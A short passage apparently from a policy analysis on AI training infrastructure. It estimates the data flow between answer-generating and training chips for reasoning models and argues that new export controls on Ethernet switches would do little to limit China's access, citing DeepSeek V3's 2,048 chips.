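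The groups that write the answers need to exchange very little data with the chips that do the training. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token, so a million answers take 40 gigabytes. The training chips have to send out the updated model, which for V3 is 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An ordinary 10 Gb/s link carries a million answers in about half a minute and the whole model in nine minutes. The groups could therefore be in different buildings or cities, as long as the developer can accept answers from a slightly outdated version of the model.

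Inside each group, however, link speed matters more than before, because reasoning models generate long answers one token at a time. This shifts demand from large scale-out networks towards fast scale-up ones. US rules already prevent Nvidia from legally selling its newest racks to China, and Huawei makes its own scale-up network for its SuperPoDs. A new control on Ethernet switches would have little effect on China's access to either.

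The first stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, still works best on one tightly connected cluster. A shortage of fast switches and network cards would hurt most in training the largest models, which can need tens of thousands of AI chips. But DeepSeek needed only 2,048 AI chips for V3, and 96 switches with Centec's 25.6 Tb/s switch chips could connect that many.
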